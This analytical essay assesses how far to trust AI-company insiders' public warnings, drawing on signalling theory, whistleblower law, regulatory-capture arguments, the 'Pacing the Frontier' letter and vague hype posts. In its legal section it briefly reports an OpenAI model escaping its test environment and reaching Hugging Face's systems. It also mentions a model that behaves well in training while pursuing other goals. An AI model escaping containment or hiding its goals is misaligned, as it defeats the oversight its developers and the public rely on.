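If signing a statement would do 3 units of damage to an insider's career and legal position, and an anonymous insider has a 20% chance of being discovered, the expected damage from an anonymous statement is 0.6. The lower risk can weaken the signal, but anonymity also removes some of the gains. An insider who didn't believe the warning and wanted attention worth 2 would get none of it, and would have no reason to risk even 0.6. But an insider with a grudge, who values hurting the company at 1 whether or not the statement is signed, would be deterred from signing and still willing to write anonymously. Readers of an anonymous warning therefore have less reason to suspect attention-seeking and more reason to suspect a grudge.

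Readers also can't check what an unnamed person earns, which shares they hold or whether their earlier predictions came true. They can't even tell whether the person works at the company unless somebody vouches for it. In this case the named signatories did so implicitly, and Kokotajlo and Ziegler, whom the Associated Press described as co-organisers, would have damaged their own credibility by inventing colleagues.

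### Opinions and confidential facts

The legal risk depends mostly on what the insider reveals. AI companies require new staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which usually still bind them after they leave. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit contract but wrote that he was "still under confidentiality obligations" from when he joined. He was free to call the company reckless, but not to publish the documents that had persuaded him.

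This may explain why the Right to Warn letter was so general. Platformer observed that the allegations felt thin, and that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying *New York Times* article concerned Microsoft, which some employees believed had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer gave the signatories' agreements as one possible reason for the lack of detail, but people with little to reveal would have written an equally vague letter.

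A general opinion about AI carries little legal risk unless the speaker is bound by a valid promise not to criticise the company. Coxon disclosed no test result, document or launch plan in his warning, and Anthropic's leaders say similar things in public. American law also strongly protects opinions from defamation claims, which generally require a false statement of fact.

Publishing a confidential fact is much riskier. The company can sue for breach of contract and ask a court to forbid further disclosures. If the information is a trade secret, the company can also sue under trade-secret law. US federal law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A training method easily qualifies if rivals would pay for it. A memo showing that managers ignored a failed safety test may not qualify,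 because it is embarrassing but of little use to a competitor. Publishing the memo could still breach the contract.

Even an insider who wins can face a large bill, because each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers. A rough estimate is:

expected legal cost = chance of being sued × (own legal fees + chance of losing × damages)

In an invented example, an employee faces a 10% chance of a lawsuit, which would bring $500,000 in legal fees and a 40% chance of losing another $1 million in damages. The expected cost is $90,000, but the worst outcome is a loss of $1.5 million. An employee with $350,000 in savings could not pay even the fees, so the threat may deter that person far more than one would expect from the $90,000 average.

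Free legal help greatly reduces the expected cost, to $40,000 in the example. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the Right to Warn group without charge, so including a private lawyer's rates would overestimate what its members risked.

Unlike most of the costs discussed so far, legal exposure falls mainly on people who tell the truth. An employee who publishes a real internal test result has broken a confidentiality agreement, while one who invents a result has revealed no secret, though the company might still sue for defamation or fire them for lying. Spence's condition requires the false statement to be more costly, but here the true one often is. The threat of a lawsuit therefore prevents many accurate disclosures. When one does appear, the company's response can help readers judge it, because a company that sues over the theft of a secret more or less admits that the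 secret was genuine.

### Who protects an insider in late 2026?

The United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers dangers to the public as well as crimes, but Sayidali and colleagues explain that it applies only to government employees. People who work for companies rely on a patchwork of laws, and their protection depends on whom they tell and whether anyone has broken a law.

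Section 1833 of title 18 of the US Code gives people immunity from trade-secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers court documents filed under seal. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, and the text mentions only trade-secret law, so an employer might still try to sue for breach of contract. It may not help an insider who fears a system that is dangerous but legal.

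The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to its staff, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement (Rule 21F-17). In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. AIWI found no public record of the agency's response.

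The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders or violations of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Anthropic's staff presumably gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. It could cover reports about safety as well as accounting, since a company may be misleading shareholders if it tells investors its models are under control while its own tests show otherwise.

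California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is the first of these to deal with AI specifically. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the text on FindLaw, it forbids them to retaliate against certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe, and report, that there is a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The protection covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to newspapers or on social media.

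The law, as published by FindLaw, defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must also come from a model that helps to make weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime largely unsupervised, or escapes control. Child-safety concerns like those of the executive OpenAI fired would probably fall outside this definition.

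Escape from control is on the list, but the damage threshold can still be a problem. Sayidali and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen the escape would have needed reasonable cause to expect damage that met the threshold, and few people could have estimated the damage in advance.

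SB 53 protects only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" who report such dangers. LawAI thinks this phrase might cover everyone who works on information security, or only part of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The protection does not cover contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. Other employees can rely on California's older whistleblower law if they report a legal violation to the authorities, which now includes violations of SB 53, such as a large developer's materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

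An employee who suffers retaliation for a protected report has a fairly good chance in court. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report. A successful plaintiff can recover legal fees. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

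SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered staff report dangers internally and anonymously. LawAI points out that employees may use this channel in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. An employee who properly reported an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore have no claim under this part of the law if they lost their anonymity and the company punished them.

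The European Union gives more protection to people who go public. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. It protects public disclosures in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or when the person reasonably believes that a breach poses an imminent danger to the public. A disclosure that meets the directive's conditions does not count as an unlawful use of a trade secret. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. The insider must still be reporting a breach of the rules. Employees in San Francisco can't count on these protections, and neither can most of Google DeepMind's staff in London, which is outside the EU.

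The proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would close part of the gap in the United States. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who tell regulators, members of Congress or their own managers that a company has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger". The danger would not have to be illegal or reach California's threshold of 50 casualties. Anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double back pay and legal fees, and no contract could waive these rights. But the bill does not list disclosures to the press or the public as protected either.

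The bill is not yet law. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no progress by June 2026 beyond the bill's referral to committee in May 2025. That June, two of its sponsors, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still debating in early December. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader House proposal from Rep. Obernolte's office, also includes whistleblower protections but was only a discussion draft when it appeared.

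American law mostly protects reports that the public never sees. An insider who takes a document to the Attorney General may be fairly safe, while one who posts the same document online may have no legal protection. A reader who sees only a vague public warning can't tell whether its author has also given officials the details.

### Five kinds of statement compared

These ratings are rough and assume a US employee with good job prospects and no binding promise to avoid criticising the company. For someone with poor prospects, career damage would be rated at least one step higher.

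| Statement | Career cost | Legal cost |
|---|---|---|
| A former employee's signed opinion about AI risk | Low | Very low |
| A current employee's signed criticism of the company, without confidential facts | Medium, mainly lost influence | Low |
| The same criticism, unsigned | Low unless discovered | Low |
| Confidential facts reported to a government official | Medium, or high if the employer finds out and retaliates | Low if they concern a suspected crime or other violation; uncertain if the danger is legal |
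| Confidential facts given to the press or posted online | High | High |

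## Subtracting what the speaker and the employer gain

An insider who gives up $250,000 in shares and then earns $400,000 from a book about it has made money by speaking out. If the book deal was predictable, someone who didn't believe the warning might have done the same, so the lost shares say little about sincerity. The reader has to subtract the rewards:

net price = expected cost − expected gains from speaking

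Gains, like costs, are valued as they looked beforehand. If the insider saw a 10% chance of the book deal, it was worth $40,000, and the net cost of speaking was $210,000. Gains that the insider would have had anyway don't count. The good that a sincere speaker hopes to do doesn't count either, because the calculation is meant to show whether someone who didn't believe the statement would also have made it.

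### What the speaker could expect

| Possible gain | Signs that the speaker foresaw it |
|---|---|
| Attention | Similar warnings had drawn large audiences, or the speaker briefed journalists first |
| Speaking fees or a book | Earlier insiders had earned money this way, or the speaker already had an agent |
| A job at a rival or an advocacy group | The new job began within weeks, or talks about it came before the warning |
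| A whistleblower award | The speaker also filed a report with an agency that pays awards |
| Standing among peers | The speaker's friends and close colleagues already held the same view |
| Shares in a competitor | The speaker owned them at the time, and the warning singled out the other company |

Attention is the easiest of these gains to overestimate in hindsight. The technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post within five days. Leike's complaint about OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million, and a resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million, so Coxon could have expected a few million at most. The *Wall Street Journal* published an article quoting him 18 minutes before he posted, so he did prepare for an audience, but a sincere person with a warning for the public would also call a newspaper.

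A new job counts as a gain only if the person prefers it to the old one. The later careers of the Right to Warn signatories suggest that a skilled researcher who speaks out can expect to find another good job, which reduces the loss but is not a gain. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. If he joins a rival lab next year, his sacrifice will look smaller.

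Whistleblower awards mostly attract insiders who have evidence, even though the size of the awards makes them look like the most suspicious gain. The SEC pays only when the information leads to a successful case, so an insider who invents a claim will rarely collect, and a post on social media earns no award by itself. The award is 10% to 30% of what the agency collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A $100 million penalty would therefore bring an insider at least $10 million.

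Standing among peers is the hardest gain to observe. In a group of friends who all fear AI, resigning in protest may win admiration, and staying may need more explaining. Shares in a competitor are easier to observe. Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, but he accused OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so he probably wasn't trying to raise their price.

### Warnings as advertising

Current employees usually own shares in their company. If a warning moves the company's value by 1%, an employee with $10 million in shares gains or loses $100,000. One post will seldom move the value that much, but managers may also reward staff who help the company and sideline those who embarrass it. So the reader needs to know whether the warning helps or hurts the company.

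The argument that the warnings help AI companies is roughly that investors are paying for future power, and a technology that could kill everyone must be powerful enough to do many profitable things first. In September 2026, when Coxon's colleagues joined in his warning, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. The warnings were also mostly about systems that don't exist yet. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stressed that the risk from current models was low. He was concerned about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. That message is good for sales because it implies that today's product is safe to buy and that the company may soon own something of almost unlimited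 power. Anthropic has also long presented itself as the lab that worries most about safety, so alarm suits its brand.

The advertising argument shows that Anthropic's staff lose little by making such statements, but it can't show that the statements are insincere. A sincere researcher who thought current models were fairly safe and future ones deadly would say the same thing.

Some evidence also suggests that warnings are bad advertising. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a complaint by the investor Gavin Baker, who blamed Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for feeding the public's dislike of AI. Baker worried that this dislike, which has contributed to opposition to data centers, was making business difficult for AI companies. Amodei replied that the cause was mainly a lack of trust, and that AI companies had not yet delivered on their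 big promises. But Baker was talking about the whole industry, and one company could still take customers from its rivals by seeming more responsible, even while the public's opinion of AI got worse.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving the companies in it. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

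Before Sacks suggested this, Vice President JD Vance had hinted in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Some on the left share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

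The economics behind the charge is sound. Much of the cost of following a rule is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing and certifying a model cost $50 million, a startup with revenue of $100 million would spend half of it. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, would spend less than 0.1%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that the big companies already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that complex certification requires.

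Sacks applied this argument to the plan Amodei published in November 2026. Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks answered that big labs could absorb such fixed costs, but that the costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses use.

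Whether he is right depends on the details of each rule. Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favor smaller ones, and many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. The 60-to-90-day wait would also fall mostly on the leading companies and give the others time to catch up. But a license that every developer needs would favor the leading companies over smaller ones.

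Sacks has a better case against a draft bill that circulated in Congress in October, which he says Anthropic wrote. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) explains that the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier system. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold that low would gradually cover many smaller companies. Sacks granted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

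The value of a favorable law must also be multiplied by the chance of getting it. In September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws. A company that wanted protection from competitors could have seen that this administration was unlikely to provide it, although state governments were more receptive.

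Even if Anthropic would profit from its proposals, its leaders may believe in them. Sacks himself conceded in March 2026 that the company's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). If so, the warnings are sincere but also benefit the company. Readers should then give the warnings less weight as evidence and examine the proposed rules separately.

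In September Sacks also told the labs to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Doing so would be a good test of sincerity, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals and get no favorable law for it. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model was a small step of this kind, although Amodei announced it in the same essay as his proposals.

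### What warnings cost the companies

Companies that talk about the dangers of their own models have already faced government restrictions. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos, an unreleased model, had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says this prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. In June the White House forced Anthropic to take its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. According to Fortune (2026), the suspension lasted several weeks, and officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

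Anthropic's revenue in May was running at $47 billion a year, or about $900 million a week. If the suspension cut its sales by a fifth for four weeks, which is only a guess, it lost more than $700 million in revenue. The government was reacting to what the models could do rather than to predictions of extinction, but an executive who watched this happen would not assume that alarming statements carry no financial risk.

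Warnings also help people who want much stricter laws than the companies do. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Congressman Ted Lieu linked an employees' letter about slowing AI to a proposed "kill-switch" bill. Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to pause AI development when Coxon resigned, and Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. A ban would hurt the leading companies most because they have the most to sell.

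A plaintiff can quote a company's own staff to show that the company knew about a danger, and a regulator can do the same to justify an investigation. New European rules that make producers strictly liable for defective products, including software, start to apply on 9 December 2026. A claimant under these rules doesn't have to prove carelessness, but a senior researcher's public statement that the company can't reliably control its models could still be useful evidence.

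The share sales added a legal risk. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that both companies would have to disclose risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. An employee who publicly describes a danger in stronger terms than the prospectus does gives disappointed shareholders something to sue over.

The September warnings did not visibly frighten investors. Anthropic listed below the $2 trillion valuation it had reportedly hoped for, but the first public trade implied roughly that much. This is weak evidence that the warnings helped, because revenue had grown more than sevenfold since the end of 2025, which was reason enough for investors to buy. Nobody at Anthropic could have been sure of this result in September.

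Sacks's charge and Baker's complaint can both be correct, because rules can give a company a larger share of a smaller market. The company gains if:

new share × new market > old share × old market

Suppose a company has 30% of a $100 billion market. If warnings lead to rules that raise its share to 45% but shrink the market by 20%, its sales grow from $30 billion to $36 billion. If the market shrinks by 40% instead, its sales fall to $27 billion. Nobody, probably not even the companies, knows which case is closer to the truth for AI. A general warning that ends in a request for regulation may therefore help the employer, while a specific admission that the employer can't do something it needs to do is much harder to explain as salesmanship.

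### Hubinger and Marks

Two current Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of Coxon's warning in September. Hubinger wrote the next day that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

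Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, said he was posting in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers' methods can only "nudge" AIs towards better behavior.

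Coxon's claim was about what people who build AI believe. Hubinger and Marks are two of those people, so their statements are direct evidence for it, and they could mislead readers only by misreporting their own views or their colleagues'. Their statements add much less to the case that AI will kill everyone, because they work at the same company as Coxon and have presumably seen much of the same evidence. Hubinger also didn't confirm Coxon's date, since Coxon warned about the end of this decade and Hubinger's ten years run to 2036.

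Hubinger and Marks risked little by saying that AI is dangerous. In July, they had both signed a letter that their chief executive also signed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead whatever the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. On 13 September, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Hubinger and Marks could not have known he would say this, but it can't have surprised them much.

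Hubinger's estimate isn't unusual either. Nolan compares it with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

The statement about having no plan deserves more weight. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, admitted shortly before a share sale that the company did not know how to solve the problem he works on. That same week, Anthropic was telling reporters that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Someone who wanted to advertise Anthropic could have stopped after the sentence about killing all humans. Such candor may make people trust the company more, and The Next Web did praise Hubinger for his honesty, but counting on that effect would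 be risky. Readers can be fairly confident that he believes there is no plan, and since this is his job, he is probably right.

Thousands of colleagues could contradict Marks's remark about senior staff, which gives him some reason to be careful. Even if he is right, senior people may be more worried because they have seen more, or because Anthropic's earliest employees joined a company founded by people who were already worried. Outsiders can learn something about the unreleased systems from his remark only if the first explanation is correct.

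### What a signature on "Pacing the Frontier" was worth

The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had far more signatories than any earlier warning by AI company staff. On 28 July, the day the letter appeared, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*. That copy has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The count later rose to 1,324, according to Willison.

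The lab employees who signed the open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, accused them of playing down the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter.

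Both are right, and the trade-off matters to anyone who treats the number as evidence. People with very different views could sign, so readers can't infer a signatory's opinion from the signature alone. One signatory at Anthropic commented that the current pace is not yet dangerous, and one at Google said that trying to slow AI without proper care could do more harm than good. Another at Anthropic called building AI smarter than humans, with no international governance, "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

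The employer's attitude also affects how strongly a signature indicates worry. Suppose that before a company takes a position, 20% of its worried employees would sign such a letter and 2% of the others would. A worried employee is then ten times as likely to sign as an unworried one. Once the company endorses the letter, signing becomes safe and perhaps good for one's career. If 40% of the worried employees and 20% of the others then sign, worried employees are only twice as likely as the others to have signed, although the letter has many more names.

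OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter when it came out. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it. Some employees may have signed earlier without knowing that their company supported it. Their signatures would be stronger evidence, but the list has no dates, so we can't identify them. The 190 or so people who signed after publication could all have known about the endorsements.

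On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Semafor contrasted his view with the support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each of the 62 signatures from Meta is therefore probably better evidence of worry than one from Anthropic. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing, which could mean that its staff were unworried or afraid to sign.

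Dozens of Anthropic employees signed anonymously even though their chief executive had signed by name. They may not have known this when they signed, or they may have feared strangers and future employers more than their boss. Either way, some evidently still saw a risk in signing by name.

Few employees signed the letter. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Even though signing took a minute and had the company's approval, the low share doesn't show that the other 90% of Anthropic's staff are unconcerned. Many may not have seen the letter, and others may have wanted something stronger.

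The 70 public comments are often more informative than the signatures. A Google employee wrote, under his own name, that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Google's managers had not, as far as anyone knows, approved that sentence in advance, and he could have signed without writing it.

### Would people who believed this quit?

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky responded to the letter, "It is their company. They could just stop." The same objection applies to individual employees. Someone who says there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, but works at a company building it, seems either not to believe the claim or not to care.

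The usual reply is that some people stay to influence the outcome. If they left, the company would hire someone less careful, or a less careful company would get ahead. Someone who believes the danger is real can find this convincing even if their influence is tiny. Suppose a safety researcher thinks that staying lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.99%. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives on average.

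The reply is weak because nobody can measure a difference of one in ten thousand. If the researcher's work instead raises the chance to 10.01%, by making the company look responsible or its models easier to sell, the same arithmetic gives an equally strong reason to leave. So the decision depends on a guess that neither outsiders nor the researcher can check. A large shareholding gives the researcher a motive to guess in favor of staying, and people can do this without noticing.

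Coxon made a related complaint that Anthropic's staff believe no one else will act responsibly. If people at several labs each think theirs is the most responsible, most of them are wrong. They could still be right that they do some good where they are.

Staying is thus weak evidence either way, because an employee who doesn't believe the warning will stay for the money and one who does may stay for the influence. The objection is stronger against people whose job is to make models more capable, since they can't point to safety research as their contribution. Some of them have considered it, including a researcher at Anthropic who has said publicly that a global moratorium lasting decades would be better than the present course. This researcher considers speeding up AI development a real downside of the job, but thinks it is valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence, and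 would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs felt the same way.

If a researcher names a condition under which they would quit, outsiders learn something when the condition comes true and the researcher stays anyway. An employee who says only "I can do more good from the inside" has made no such commitment, and could say it for an entire career. The claim would be more credible if the employee named a decision they had changed, such as a postponed launch, and if colleagues who disagree with them confirmed it.

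Readers can also look at what someone believed before they could profit from it. Hubinger was the lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how an AI system might behave well in training while pursuing other goals. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its share price can't have caused his concern. That makes it more likely that he means what he says about the danger, though it doesn't show whether he would have stayed at Anthropic this long without the shares.

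An employee's spending and choice of work are further clues to their motives. Someone who gives away most of their shares, or moves from building more capable models to safety research at lower pay, has kept the influence and given up some of the money. Someone who stays for the influence should also be willing to support rules that would hurt their own company. If an employee's proposals always match the employer's lobbying, the reader can't tell whether the employee believes in them or just finds them convenient.

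## Reading hints and vague posts from current employees

Hubinger and Marks wrote plain sentences that readers can hold them to. Many posts by current staff are much vaguer. Vagueposting means hinting on social media that one knows something important without stating a claim that anyone could check. Such a post would look the same whether its author had seen something remarkable or was only enjoying the attention.

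### The OpenAI hints of December 2024 and January 2025

In early December 2024, a few days after OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1, OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi wrote on X that "we have already achieved AGI". Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*, pointed out that Kazemi meant a system "better than most humans at most tasks", not one better than any human at any task. His definition is much looser than the usual one. Anyone could already use o1, so his post was mostly an opinion about a public product, but the headline made it sound like news from inside the company.

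Later that month OpenAI announced o3, a stronger model that the public could not yet use, and the hints became harder to check. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025), the researcher Stephen McAleer wrote in January that he missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". Readers could infer that OpenAI now knew how, although McAleer hadn't said so explicitly. Altman wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI.

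*Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a widely shared comment in which the writer Gwern Branwen suggested why OpenAI staff had become "almost euphorically, optimistic" on Twitter. He argued that each reasoning model could produce training data for the next, so the company might have reached the point where its systems could improve themselves. Branwen was guessing from public information. Thane Ruthenis, who reconstructed the episode on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, complained that people repeated the comment as a claim that OpenAI's staff were close to superintelligence, when Branwen had meant that they might feel close.

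Several anonymous accounts also implied that OpenAI had just trained a model whose abilities frightened its own researchers. When a news story revealed that OpenAI had built a specialised biology model, the accounts began to say that the rumoured model had also made a discovery in health and longevity. By the end they were promising superintelligence in "weeks, not years".

On Friday 17 January, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, complained of "lots of vague AI hype" and wrote that the company had not yet achieved superintelligence and still had many research problems to solve. On Monday Altman told followers to "chill and cut your expectations 100x", though he also promised "some very cool stuff". Three days later, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites. By then, Fortune (2025) was warning readers to scrutinise whatever the company released, because of a dispute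 over FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI had used to show off o3.

Ruthenis found no sign that the anonymous accounts belonged to OpenAI staff. They had simply started to behave as if everyone knew they were insiders, and one of them claimed to be blackmailing OpenAI's leaders into letting him post secrets. No employee posting under a real name supported their story, and Brown contradicted it. Ruthenis still leaned slightly towards the theory that OpenAI had organised the whole thing, mainly because of an Axios story about "PhD-level superagents" that came out between Brown's post and Altman's. According to the story, OpenAI staff were excited and spooked by recent progress, and Ruthenis was sure that the company had coordinated it. But even if OpenAI did brief Axios, that would not show that it ran the anonymous accounts. Ruthenis acknowledged that a leak from a newspaper or a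 lucky guess could explain why the accounts' posts partly fitted the news.

Nearly all the alarming detail came from strangers. The real employees had written only that o1 met a loose definition of AGI, that creating superintelligence no longer seemed mysterious, and that they were excited.

### What a hint costs and what it can earn

A vague post takes a minute to write. It reveals nothing confidential, so the company has no grounds to sue. It rarely annoys a manager if it makes the company sound impressive, and nobody can prove it wrong later. McAleer would have risked more by writing that OpenAI would have superintelligence by a specific date, because readers could have reminded him of the prediction if it failed.

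Hints from staff can help their employer recruit and raise money. Suppose an engineer has offers from two AI companies, each including $1 million in shares. If hints from one company's staff convince her that its shares will do 30% better, its offer looks $300,000 more attractive, at no expense to the company. Hints can also sway investors. At the end of March 2025, OpenAI announced a funding round that valued it at $300 billion, so each extra 1% was worth $3 billion to its owners, including staff with shares. The staff who posted in January had no financial reason to sound less excited. However, nobody has shown that their posts affected the price, and large investors can ask to see the models.

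The essay *Against credulous AI hype* makes a similar accusation against Anthropic, arguing that the company may have published impressive claims about an unreleased model to build excitement before its share listing. This motive is plausible, but a company whose model really was impressive would have the same motive.

Too much excitement can also hurt the company. Readers who expected AGI in January 2025 were bound to be disappointed by a tool for filling in web forms, which is probably one reason Altman stepped in. An employer therefore usually wants the public to be only somewhat more impressed than the facts justify. Economists have a model of how much a speaker with this bias can convey.

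### Why the most excited message is the least precise

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when statements carry no direct penalty and the speaker's interests differ a little from the listener's, a well-informed speaker can convey only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, and Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, work through the simplest case for their students.

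Suppose a new model can be scored from 0, which means it barely improves on the last one, to 1, which means it changes the world, and every score is equally likely. An employee knows the score, and a reader wants to know it. The employee wants the reader to believe a score that is higher than the true one by b. If b is 0.05 and the true score is 0.60, the employee would most like the reader to believe 0.65. The employee doesn't want the reader to go far above that, and would rather the reader believed 0.60 than 0.80.

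The reader can't rely on exact numbers here. If the reader took them at face value, the employee would say 0.65 when the truth was 0.60. If the reader learned to subtract 0.05, the employee would say 0.70, and so on. Farrell and Rabin explain that the reader can avoid this by drawing only one of a few possible conclusions, because moving the reader up to the next one would then exaggerate more than the employee wants.

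Suppose the employee can choose between "decent", "strong" and "incredible". The reader knows roughly which range of values each word covers and, because all values within a range are equally likely, guesses the middle one. An employee whose value is on the line between two ranges must be equally happy with either word. If employees at the line preferred the stronger word, those just below it would start using that word too, and the line would move down.

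An employee whose truth lies exactly on a line wants the reader to believe that value plus b. The two words are equally good only if this target is halfway between the middles of the two ranges. Working that out gives a rule for where the lines must be:

next line = 2 × this line − previous line + 4b

Each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 when b is 0.05. If the lowest range has width w, three ranges have widths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4. They must add up to 1, so 3w + 0.6 = 1 and w is about 0.13. "Decent" then covers 0 to 0.13, "strong" covers 0.13 to 0.47, and "incredible" covers 0.47 to 1. A fourth range won't fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1.

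The line at 0.47 shows why no employee gains by switching words. An employee at that line wants the reader to believe about 0.52. "Strong" would lead the reader to believe 0.30 and "incredible" 0.73, so both miss by about 0.22. An employee with a slightly worse model would still like to exaggerate, but prefers "strong" because "incredible" would exaggerate more than they want.

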